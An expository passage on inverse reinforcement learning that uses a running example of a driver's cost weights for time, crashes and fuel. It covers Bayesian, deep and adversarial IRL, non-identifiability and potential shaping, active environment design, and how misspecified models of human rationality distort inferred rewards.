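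Suppose $w_t$ is 0.25 and $w_r$ is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 5. With the exponential formula, a driver takes Plan B with probability 0.39, 0.66 or 0.31 respectively. After one trip by Plan B, the three values of $w_r$ have probabilities of 29, 48 and 23 per cent. One trip leaves much of the uncertainty, and a method that returned only $w_r = 1$ would not show this. After ten trips, all by Plan B, the middle value has a probability of 99 per cent. That figure depends on the prior, because a value missing from the original three can never gain any probability.

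The analyst can also use the prior to include outside knowledge. If most states in a task probably have no reward, the analyst can choose a prior that favours rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's linear programme is a special case of their own method. With one such prior and an expert who always acts optimally, the programme returns the single most probable reward.

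The planner can minimise expected loss by choosing the best policy for the average reward, without considering every possible reward separately. This works because total reward is linear in the rewards of the individual states. After one trip by Plan B, the average of $w_r$ is 1.65, and Plan B has the lowest cost at that value.

A real task has too many possible rewards to list. Ramachandran and Amir therefore sampled them using a random walk that changes the reward slightly at each step and spends more time on rewards that explain the behaviour well. Each change can alter the best policy, so the computer has to check whether the current policy is still the best and recompute it if not. The method worked on small tasks, but this repeated computation made Bayesian methods impractical for larger ones for years.

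Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of that work by reversing the order of the calculation. They first infer the *Q-value* of each action, which is the total reward to expect from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. If the Q-values are known, the reward follows from a subtraction:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

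The last term is the discounted value of the next state $s'$, averaged over the possible next states. Computing Q-values from rewards would require solving the whole task. A neural network estimates an average and a margin of error for each Q-value, and the formula converts both into an estimate of the reward.

On 100 random grids, the method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time. The intervals of an earlier fast method were badly overconfident, containing it only 52 per cent of the time. The new method is also the first Bayesian one to learn from raw images. With 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari games, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, which is within the noise of the 20.0 and 740 scored by a leading method that gives no margin of error.

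Its advantage is therefore mostly that it measures its own uncertainty, which a designer can use to choose the next demonstration. In a simulated moon landing, Bajgar and colleagues let the program choose the situations in which the expert would act. It learned considerably faster than when the situations were chosen at random.

### Costs without hand-picked features

The methods of 2000 to 2008 mostly need someone to choose the features. A neural network can instead take in the raw state, such as positions or camera images, and output a cost. The maximum-entropy update still works, but the sum $Z$ now covers every possible movement of a car or robot arm, so a pass over a map can't compute it.

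Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates the sum from samples. Low-cost trajectories contribute nearly all of it, so the samples need to include many of them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the method as a loop in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. The first step trains the cost network to give lower costs to the expert's trajectories than to the others. The second trains a policy to keep the current cost low, and that policy produces new trajectories for the next round. The loop stops when the cost stabilizes and the policy behaves like the expert.

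At first, the policy produces trajectories to which the network wrongly assigns a low cost. For example, a car might cut across a pavement, which never happens in the demonstrations. Once these trajectories are added to the samples, training the network raises their cost. The policy thus serves the same purpose as the growing list of rivals in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

Sampling can take a lot of computation, and poor samples can ruin the result. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, returned to weighted sums of features so as to need fewer samples. In each round, their program solves the task under its current cost and adds the solution to its samples. It accepts a change in the weights only if the new solution is closer to the demonstration, in its features or in its cost.

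In three simulated tasks, where a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, the program needed one demonstration and between two and six rounds, and it kept only the latest sample. Two older methods started with 20 random variations of the demonstration. One failed to learn to avoid the obstacles, and in one task the other gave the obstacles so much weight that the point never reached the goal when it started behind them. The demonstrations came from a cost built with the same kinds of features the program used, so the tests don't show how well it works when the features are wrong.

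### A contest between two networks

Adversarial methods replace the estimate of $Z$ with a contest. One network, the *generator*, produces trajectories, and another, the *discriminator*, guesses whether a given trajectory came from the expert. As *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, Finn and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL if the discriminator has the form

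$$D(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)}{p(\tau) + q(\tau)}, \qquad p(\tau) = \frac{e^{-\text{cost}(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the generator produces it. If the generator produces a certain drive twice as often as the cost implies, then $D$ is 1/3 and the drive is probably a fake. The only adjustable parts of the discriminator are the cost and $Z$, so training it to spot fakes also trains the cost. When neither network can improve, the generator produces each drive exactly as often as the cost implies.

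Scoring whole trajectories makes learning erratic, because one score has to cover hundreds of actions. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead scores each action in the state where it was taken. It also separates the reward from the effects of a particular environment. According to Mario Martin's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, guided cost learning doesn't do this, so its rewards transfer poorly to new settings.

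Rawat and Rust point out that adversarial methods can learn by trying actions and observing the results, without the probability of every next state that Ziebart and colleagues' original algorithm needs. They also report that, with a simple discriminator and enough data, adversarial training amounts to a standard way of fitting economic models, in which simulated averages have to match observed ones, and that it automatically gives the most weight to the most informative averages.

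A closely related method, generative adversarial imitation learning, drops the requirement that the discriminator contain a cost. It trains a policy that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert. Because it produces only this policy, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classify it as imitation rather than IRL. It may be enough for an engineer who wants a car to drive like the expert on similar roads, but not for one who wants to know how strongly the driver prefers to avoid a crash.

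Flexible costs also allow new kinds of demonstration. In one system that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe, the demonstrations are videos of people doing a task. Software detects the objects in each frame and summarises how they relate. The cost is the distance between the current summary and that of the finished task. Because the summary leaves out appearance, a robot can learn from a video that looks nothing like its surroundings.

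One drawback of this flexibility is that the weights can no longer be interpreted. Ziebart and colleagues could express the cost of a stretch of road to a taxi driver in seconds, whereas a neural network has thousands or millions of parameters, none of which corresponds to the cost of a crash. Mehrdad and colleagues give this as one reason for keeping weighted sums, along with the ease of putting such costs into existing control software. The other main drawback is computing time, since most of these methods repeatedly train a policy as the cost changes. A 2023 method in the same survey saves some of this time by restarting the learner from states that the expert visited, so that it doesn't have to find its own way there. The learner can easily be restarted this way in a simulator, but not on a road.

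## Why can the same behaviour fit many cost functions?

A driver who always takes Plan B may value avoiding one crash per million trips at 0.50 euros or at 1 euro, since the choice is consistent with any value from 0.25 to 3.4 euros. Watching the driver make the same trip a thousand more times would not show which value is right. A cost function is *identifiable* if unlimited data on the available behaviour would single it out, and most cost functions are not identifiable. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell called this problem *degeneracy* and treated it as a key issue for every method they proposed.

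### Costs that fit any driver

The simplest cost function that fits any driver's behaviour, good or bad, is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another trivial solution, which rewards the expert's action in each state and no others. This fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates it.

Multiplying a cost function by a positive constant doesn't change the behaviour it predicts either, because the same plan still has the lowest cost. The three-plan example avoids this problem by fixing the fuel weight at 1.

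### A toll with a refund

Suppose a driver can get to work over a bridge or through a tunnel. An observer's cost function includes a 5-euro charge for driving onto the bridge and a 5-euro refund for driving off it. The two cancel out, so the best route is the same as it would be without them. The observer therefore can't tell from the driver's behaviour whether they belong in the function.

Ng, Harada and Russell described the general form of such changes in 1999. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, explains their result. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the discounted additions are

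$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and every later term appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Without discounting, this requires a trip that ends in a state with zero potential. The starting state doesn't depend on what the agent does next, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

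The course notes *Reward Shaping* explain that the additions do not change the gap in value between any two actions in a state. A driver who makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often, would therefore also behave the same with or without the additions.

This result means that a family of rewards fits the expert's behaviour equally well, with one free number for each state. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other additive change preserves the best policies for every possible set of transition probabilities. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, the additions must cancel around any closed loop. If a loop earned a net bonus, an agent could keep gaining reward by repeating it forever.

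### Crashes that never happen

Suppose a driver loses time worth 2 euros by staying behind a slow lorry, rather than overtaking at a 1-in-1,000 risk of a serious crash. If staying was the cheaper choice, a crash must cost this driver at least 2,000 euros. It could also cost 2 million euros, because the choice sets no upper limit.

The difference between the two crash costs affects what the car does behind the next lorry. Suppose overtaking would save 10 euros but carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash. If a crash costs 2,000 euros, the expected loss from crashing is only 0.20 euros, so the car overtakes. If a crash costs 2 million euros, the expected loss is 200 euros, so the car stays behind the lorry.

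Upper limits come only from risks that a driver accepts, as when the driver in the three-plan example passed up Plan C, and lower limits come from risks that the driver refuses. The most tempting risk the driver refuses sets the highest lower limit. A careful driver on ordinary roads may never face a choice that shows how much they would give up to avoid a crash.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general proof that the reward can vary greatly, though not arbitrarily, in states an optimal expert could reach but never does. If the reward in such a state is very high, the reward for entering it must be low enough to compensate, since otherwise the expert would have gone there.

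More recordings of good driving add little. At the American rate of about one death per 100 million miles, the 100,000 miles that the Pittsburgh taxis covered would include about 0.001 deaths on average. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) note in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that risky situations may be rare in natural demonstrations, although they are often where a system most needs to be reliable.

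### A new trip

The uncertainty about $w_r$ does no harm on the original trip, because 0.5 and 1 both lead to Plan B. Now suppose the car has to make a different trip, with two possible plans:

| Plan | Minutes | Crashes per million trips | Fuel (euros) | Cost if $w_r = 0.5$ | Cost if $w_r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20 | 5 | 3.00 | 10.50 | 13.00 |
| F | 30 | 2 | 2.40 | 10.90 | 11.90 |

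A car that uses a weight of 0.5 takes Plan E, and one that uses a weight of 1 takes Plan F. If the driver's true weight is 1, a car that uses 0.5 wastes 1.10 euros a trip and causes three extra crashes per million trips. If the true weight is 0.5, a car that uses 1 wastes 0.40 euros a trip.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes measuring such losses and planning for the worst reward that fits the evidence. If $w_r$ can be anywhere between 0.25 and 3.4, Plan E could cost as much as 25.00 euros and Plan F at most 16.70, so a car that follows this rule takes F. But the rule needs an upper limit on the cost of a crash. Without one, it would favour the plan with the fewest crashes no matter how slow it was, a flaw shared by strict rankings of aims.

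### When the roads change

The toll with a refund can also lead to wrong choices in new conditions. Suppose the bridge route really costs 10 euros and the tunnel 12, and the recovered function adds the 5-euro charge to the turn towards the bridge. A diversion then sends every car that makes this turn onto a ring road, for a total of 11 euros. The driver would still make the turn, but a car that uses the recovered function would take the tunnel, because the function adds the charge without the refund and puts the cost of the diverted route at 16 euros.

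If the penalty applied to arriving on the bridge, the diverted car would not incur it. Ng, Harada and Russell's additions to the reward leave the optimal behaviour unchanged under any transition probabilities because they depend on the state the car actually reaches. Many methods instead recover a reward for each state and action, so any additions hidden in that reward reflect the transition probabilities in place when the expert was observed.

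Letting the cost depend on the next state creates a different ambiguity, because different costs for the possible outcomes can give the same average. Suppose that a lane change in heavy traffic goes smoothly nine times out of ten and otherwise ends in a near miss, and that a driver acts as if changing lanes costs 1 euro on average. This fits a cost of 0 euros for a smooth change and 10 for a near miss. It also fits a cost of 2 euros for a smooth change and −8 for a near miss, as if the driver enjoyed near misses. If rain makes half of all lane changes end in near misses, the average cost becomes 5 euros with the first pair of costs and −3 with the second, so a car using the second pair would change lanes as often as possible.

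Skalse and colleagues proved that if a method can learn only the average reward of each action, the reward it recovers can imply any average for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. A weighted sum of sensible features would rule out a reward for near misses, but because of the analyst's choice of features, not the driver's behaviour.

### Disliking the manoeuvre or the lane

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains open when the expert acts with some randomness. They assume that the observer knows the expert's probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action in each state, the transition probabilities $P$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the degree of randomness $\lambda$. The rewards that fit are then

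$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $v$ can assign any number to each state. Each choice of $v$ gives exactly one reward, and $v(s)$ is then the long-run value of being in state $s$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The behaviour supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free.

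On the two-lane road from the linear programme, suppose a driver picks the clear lane 90 per cent of the time, whichever lane the car is in. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and $\lambda$ be 1. If $v$ is zero in both lanes, the reward is −0.11 for steering to the clear lane and −2.30 for steering to the lorry's lane, so the driver dislikes steering there. The same behaviour also fits a reward with $v$ equal to 1.05 in the clear lane and −1.39 in the lorry's. That reward is 0 in the clear lane and −2.44 behind the lorry, whatever the driver does next, so the driver dislikes being behind the lorry.

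On this road, both rewards always predict the same 90 per cent. Their predictions would differ if a barrier kept each car in its lane for the next kilometre. A driver who dislikes the manoeuvre would mind the wrong lane only when choosing it, while one who dislikes being in that lane would mind it for the whole kilometre. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted, which here means assuming that the driver dislikes the manoeuvre.

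A second set of observations can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose another driver has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5, and so cares less about the future. If both drivers dislike the manoeuvre, the second driver also picks the clear lane 90 per cent of the time. If they dislike being behind the lorry, the second driver picks it only 77 per cent of the time, because part of the benefit of the clear lane comes later. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, either determines the reward up to an added constant or shows that no single reward fits both. The environments must differ enough that any change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, would alter behaviour in at least one of them.

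An analyst can also narrow the possibilities by assuming that the reward depends only on where the car is. Under that assumption, the drivers must dislike being behind the lorry. The assumption is partly testable, because no such reward would fit a driver who picked the clear lane 90 per cent of the time when starting in one lane and 60 per cent when starting in the other.

Other assumptions are only conventions. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues study how to carry a reward from one environment to another, for example from a test track to city streets, in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They first fix the average reward in each state under a chosen reference policy, which leaves one reward from the family that fits. They then show that solving for the source reward and the target policy together makes the result less sensitive to certain errors in the source estimate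 than solving for one after the other. Their experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agree with this analysis. But more data cannot correct a wrong convention. For instance, setting the reward for steering to the clear lane to zero in both lanes would mean assuming that the driver dislikes the manoeuvre.

### Two icy roads

Cao and colleagues' theorem assumes exact knowledge of what each expert does, but a real observer has only a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this matters with an example that has two states and two actions. The expert wants to be in one of the states. Its actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and only a slight effect in the second. The two environments pass the mathematical test for being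 different, yet the opposite of the true reward fits both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward does very badly.

An observer who watched drivers on two icy roads, where steering hardly works, would learn little about which lane they prefer, because their preferences would have almost no effect on what they do.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment leaves certain changes to the reward undetectable, and these changes form a flat surface in the space of all rewards. Two such surfaces always share the direction that adds a constant. The relevant angle $\theta$ measures how far apart the surfaces are otherwise. If the recovered reward makes both experts optimal to within $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss in any new environment is at most

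$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{C \sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $C$ depends on the task. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. The constants can be very large, so this is a worst-case guarantee and a poor forecast of what usually happens. More predictable experts also weaken it, because they less often show how much worse the alternatives are.

The researchers tested the idea on a grid where wind pushes the agent off course, using one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. They varied the wind's strength and gave the algorithm between 1,000 and a million demonstrations per expert. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the recovered rewards then worked better in a south wind and on a grid with the controls swapped.

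### Choosing what to ask

An observer who can choose the expert's tasks can learn much faster. The observer could narrow the range of 0.25 to 3.4 for $w_r$ by offering the driver a choice between saving 7.3 minutes, worth about 1.83 euros, and avoiding one crash per million trips. Either answer halves the range, so five such choices would reduce its width from 3.15 euros to about 0.10.

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) use this kind of search in a setting where one person faces a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, such as for parallel parking, but the person also brings unstated concerns to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. If the program can design the tasks, it can test every state at once, so the number of demonstrations it needs depends only on the precision required.

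If the program doesn't choose the tasks, it proposes a policy for each one as it arrives, and the person gives a demonstration only when the proposal is clearly worse than what they would have done. The program keeps track of the region of weights that are still possible and plans with the weights at its centre. Each such mistake rules out about half of the remaining region. With three features, weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the upper bound is about 100 mistakes in total, however many tasks follow.

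This protocol relies on the person to recognise a bad proposal. Amin and colleagues suggest that a flaw the person doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That seems reasonable for a badly parked car, but hardly anyone could tell from two plans that one leads to five crashes per million trips and the other to two.

Changing the environment can also narrow down which cost functions fit an expert's behaviour. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses a maze with three goals and some squares of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so more demonstrations never reveal the other two. The paper's program moves the walls between demonstrations, and after three mazes it had found all the goals and most of the lava.

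It chooses the maze where its best current plan has the highest expected loss. If 0.5 and 1 are equally likely values of $w_r$, the original three-plan trip has an expected loss of zero, because B is the best plan for both values. On the trip with Plans E and F, F is the better choice, but it loses 0.40 euros half the time, or 0.20 euros on average. The rule would therefore select that trip for the driver to make, and the driver's choice of plan would show which value of $w_r$ is correct.

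A poor rule for choosing which demonstrations to request can stop the program from learning. One earlier method requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues showed that it can keep choosing a "jail" square that the agent can't leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert acts at random and stays unpredictable, and the program learns nothing.

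Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first method that chooses environments for demonstrations and has a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs to learn a transferable reward. Their program tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks the environment that would reveal most about the least certain parts of that estimate. After the initial phase, the bound on the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. A further loss can remain in new environments if success there depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

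The experiments tested the method on small random tasks with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Training environments all differ about equally | Training environments differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
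| Active choice after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

When the environments all differed about equally, using several of them mattered more than choosing them carefully. Careful choice helped most when some environments were nearly redundant and others were unusual. The version without an initial phase did slightly better than the one the guarantee covers, which suggests that the program needs less preparation than the theory requires.

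In the two rows for methods trained in a single environment, the recovered reward did worse in new environments than the copied policy. This is evidence against the claim that rewards transfer better than policies.

In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where no goal could be reached. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary squares were equally good. All these tasks are small enough for a computer to list every state, and the program was given the expert's level of randomness. A real junction is also much harder to rearrange than a maze or a driving simulator.

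### When copying is enough

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng argued that this ambiguity does no harm, because their guarantee of near-expert performance holds whatever the expert's real weights are. Skalse and colleagues agree that a unique reward is often unnecessary. If every reward that fits leads to the same behaviour, it doesn't matter which one a method returns. Most of the kinds of data they studied are sufficient for finding a good policy in the environment where the expert acted.

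The reply is correct when the setting stays the same, but it weakens the case for inferring a cost. Amin and colleagues point out that if the task never changes, a program can simply imitate the first demonstration. In Villin and colleagues' tests, imitation was competitive with IRL when all the environments revealed the same things about the reward. The strongest arguments for IRL are that a cost can guide behaviour in new situations and explain what someone wants, and the ambiguity harms these two uses most.

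Explaining behaviour requires more information than acting well does. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues note that a program that only has to act well can stop asking about two actions once it knows which is better. A biologist studying what motivates a mouse in a maze, or a researcher studying drivers' preferences, may still need to know how much better that action is.

Few real tasks repeat exactly, but small changes are less risky than large ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a reward learned from a single expert still works approximately in environments close enough to the original, though the guarantee weakens as the environments diverge. A new traffic light on a familiar commute may be close enough. The trip with Plans E and F has the same features and driver as the original trip, but it differs enough for the choice between 0.5 and 1 to matter.

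## What if the expert makes mistakes or wants the wrong things?

If a driver takes Plan A, the fastest of the three plans and the one with the most crashes, an observer who assumes that A had the lowest cost will conclude that $w_r$ is at most 0.25, meaning that the driver acts as if a crash cost no more than 250,000 euros. But the driver may have meant to take Plan B and missed the turn, may think crashes are rarer than they are, or may know the exact risk and accept it because other people would bear most of the harm.

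We can infer almost nothing about $w_r$ from a missed turn. If the driver has a false belief, the real $w_r$ could be well above 0.25. In the third case, the inference is right about the driver, but other road users would not want a car to act on it.

Every IRL method needs a rule that links costs to behaviour, and the answer depends on the rule. Most methods use one of three, according to Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under *optimality*, the expert always takes a best action. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the expert takes each action with probability

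$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the action's Q-value, or total expected reward, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the expert picks good actions. The maximum-entropy model is similar but also takes account of the randomness in the expert's later choices.

Random mistakes are a serious problem only under the optimality rule, which requires every plan the driver takes to tie for the lowest cost. If a driver takes Plan B nine times and misses the turn once, ending up on Plan A, that one trip forces $w_r$ to be exactly 0.25. With time still priced at 0.25 euros a minute, the exponential formula gives about 0.99. Neither rule accounts for mistakes that go the same way every time.

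### A driver who underestimates crashes

A driver who believes that crashes are a quarter as likely as they are will expect 1 crash per million trips on Plan A and 0.5 on Plan B. Choosing A over B then implies

$$8.00 + w_r \le 8.50 + 0.5w_r \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_r \le 1.$$

The comparison with Plan C shows only that this driver values avoiding a crash at no more than 1 million euros, so the observer's limit of 250,000 euros may be four times too low.

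If the driver's real $w_r$ is 0.9, Plan A costs 11.60 euros at the true crash rates and Plan B costs 10.30. The driver loses 1.30 euros a trip without knowing it, and so does the owner of a car that learns from this driver.

Watching more trips doesn't help. If the driver underestimates every crash risk by the same factor, then on any road a weight of 0.9 produces exactly the same choices as a weight of 0.225 with correct beliefs. Changing the environment doesn't help either, though it can resolve much of the ambiguity when the expert is perfect. The observer needs evidence about the belief itself, for example from asking the driver how common crashes are, or from telling the driver the true rates and seeing whether they switch to Plan B.

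A driver who has never heard of Plan B causes a similar error. Choosing A over C shows only that $w_r$ is at most 0.88, but an observer who thinks the driver also considered B will set the limit at 0.25. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examined such mismatches in small grid tasks. In one task, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might who took "goal" to mean "end". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered routes that ended elsewhere.

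### Inferring what people believe

Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust describe it as strong and point out that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions make it implicitly.

Assuming rational expectations is attractive because it removes most of the unknowns. By one count, a task with ten states and two actions has 211 unknowns: one discount factor, ten rewards and 200 beliefs about what follows each action. The expert's behaviour supplies only ten numbers. If we assume the expert's beliefs match reality, an analyst can estimate all 200 from records of what actually happened.

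If we know the reward instead, we can infer the expert's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where we can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game. Anderson and colleagues used this assumption, with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, to infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning. They attributed the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. Similarly, if we knew that $w_r$ was 1, choosing Plan A would show that the driver thought crashes were at most a quarter as likely as they are.

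When neither the expert's reward nor their beliefs are known, the analyst must make an assumption about how beliefs go wrong. Hoiles and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, assume that attention has a cost and that people decide how much information to gather before they act. This lets the analyst estimate both the reward and the cost of attention. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly, or on whether their mistakes come from poor planning or false beliefs.

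### A driver who wants to crash

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an analyst can't avoid these assumptions by looking for the simplest combination of preferences and mistakes that explains the behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ paired with a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $p(R)$.

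Any reward function fits any policy if the planner is strange enough. Here are some pairs that fit a driver who takes Plan A:

- The driver wants a cheap, quick and safe trip, and plans well except for underestimating crashes.
- The driver wants nothing at all and takes Plan A regardless.
- The driver gets a reward for each action they in fact take, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
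- The driver wants slow, expensive trips with many crashes, and plans so badly that they always do the opposite of what would achieve this.

All these pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing more of the driver's choices cannot tell them apart. Without some assumption about the planner, the possible loss is large. For any policy a machine follows, some reward function that fits the driver's behaviour would make the policy's shortfall at least half the largest possible.

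Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The second and third pairs in the list add almost nothing to the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The last pair is the first with a minus sign added to both the reward and the planner, so it is about as simple as the first.

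The realistic explanation is probably more complex than the trivial ones because its planner has to reproduce the details of human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about complexity as a conjecture. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on it and requires only a reasonable programming language.

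People nonetheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough. Even a very weak assumption, that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, rules out the driver who wants to crash. But this assumption doesn't help with the more practical question of whether the driver cares little about crashes or underestimates them.

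Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help with that. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and wants either to win his money or to please him by losing. She calls his bet. If she judged her chances from the cards, she expected to win, so she wants the money. If she judged them from Bob's confident manner, she expected to lose, so she wants to please him. Her action is the same in both cases, but an observer who knows how she reasoned can infer her goal. With a real person, someone would first have to work out that reasoning.

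*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, using a separate rule to link each type of feedback to the reward. In the rule for stops, a supervisor becomes more likely to intervene as the machine's mistakes add up. On the paper's benchmarks, combining several types of feedback worked better than using any one alone and produced policies that were more robust to changes in the environment. The method still treats demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational, so it corrects for a demonstrator's false belief only if some of the other feedback is unaffected by that belief. A driver who underestimates the risk of a crash will misjudge two routes as badly in a survey as on the road, unless the survey states the crash rates.

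A program could also learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposed doing this with demonstrations of several similar tasks. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), the 2019 paper concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

### Which wrong assumptions still work

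No rule describes people exactly, so it matters how wrong a rule can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. In 2022, Skalse and Abate answered this question for the three standard rules, assuming unlimited data. They counted an inferred reward as successful if it had the same best policies as the true reward or, by a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

| Assumed rule | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
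|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even if the rule is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the best action remains the most likely | Only a wrong value of $\beta$ |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but hard to describe simply | Only a wrong degree of randomness |

A driver with an old habit illustrates the difference between the two standards. Plan B is best for the driver, C second and A worst, but the driver takes B on 70 per cent of trips, A on 20 per cent out of habit, and C on 10 per cent. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and lets each plan have any cost will rank the plans B, A, C from best to worst. A car that uses these costs correctly will take Plan B. If roadworks close that route, however, the car will take Plan A when C would have been better.

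Boltzmann rationality therefore allows for slips and some habits, but not for the false belief in the earlier example, because that driver most often chooses a plan that isn't best by the driver's own weights.

None of the three rules tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The result for the discount factor surprised Skalse and Abate, since researchers often choose this number somewhat arbitrarily. They had expected a nearly correct value to lead to nearly correct behaviour.

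### How a small error can grow

Two years later, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that there is no such guarantee. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both functions rank all policies identically. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance between the true reward and the inferred one can reach 0.5, at which point the two are nearly unrelated.

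The toll with a refund shows why. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the driver's is really 0.99. The recovered cost function might include a 5-euro toll for entering the bridge and a refund of 5.56 euros one step later. At a discount factor of 0.90 the two cancel, so the driver's behaviour gives no evidence against them. If a car plans with the correct factor of 0.99, the refund is worth 5.50 euros and the bridge looks 0.50 euros cheaper than it is. A toll of 500 euros with a matching refund would fit the behaviour just as well, but the error would be 50 euros. Even if the two discount factors were almost equal, the error would grow without limit as the toll increased.

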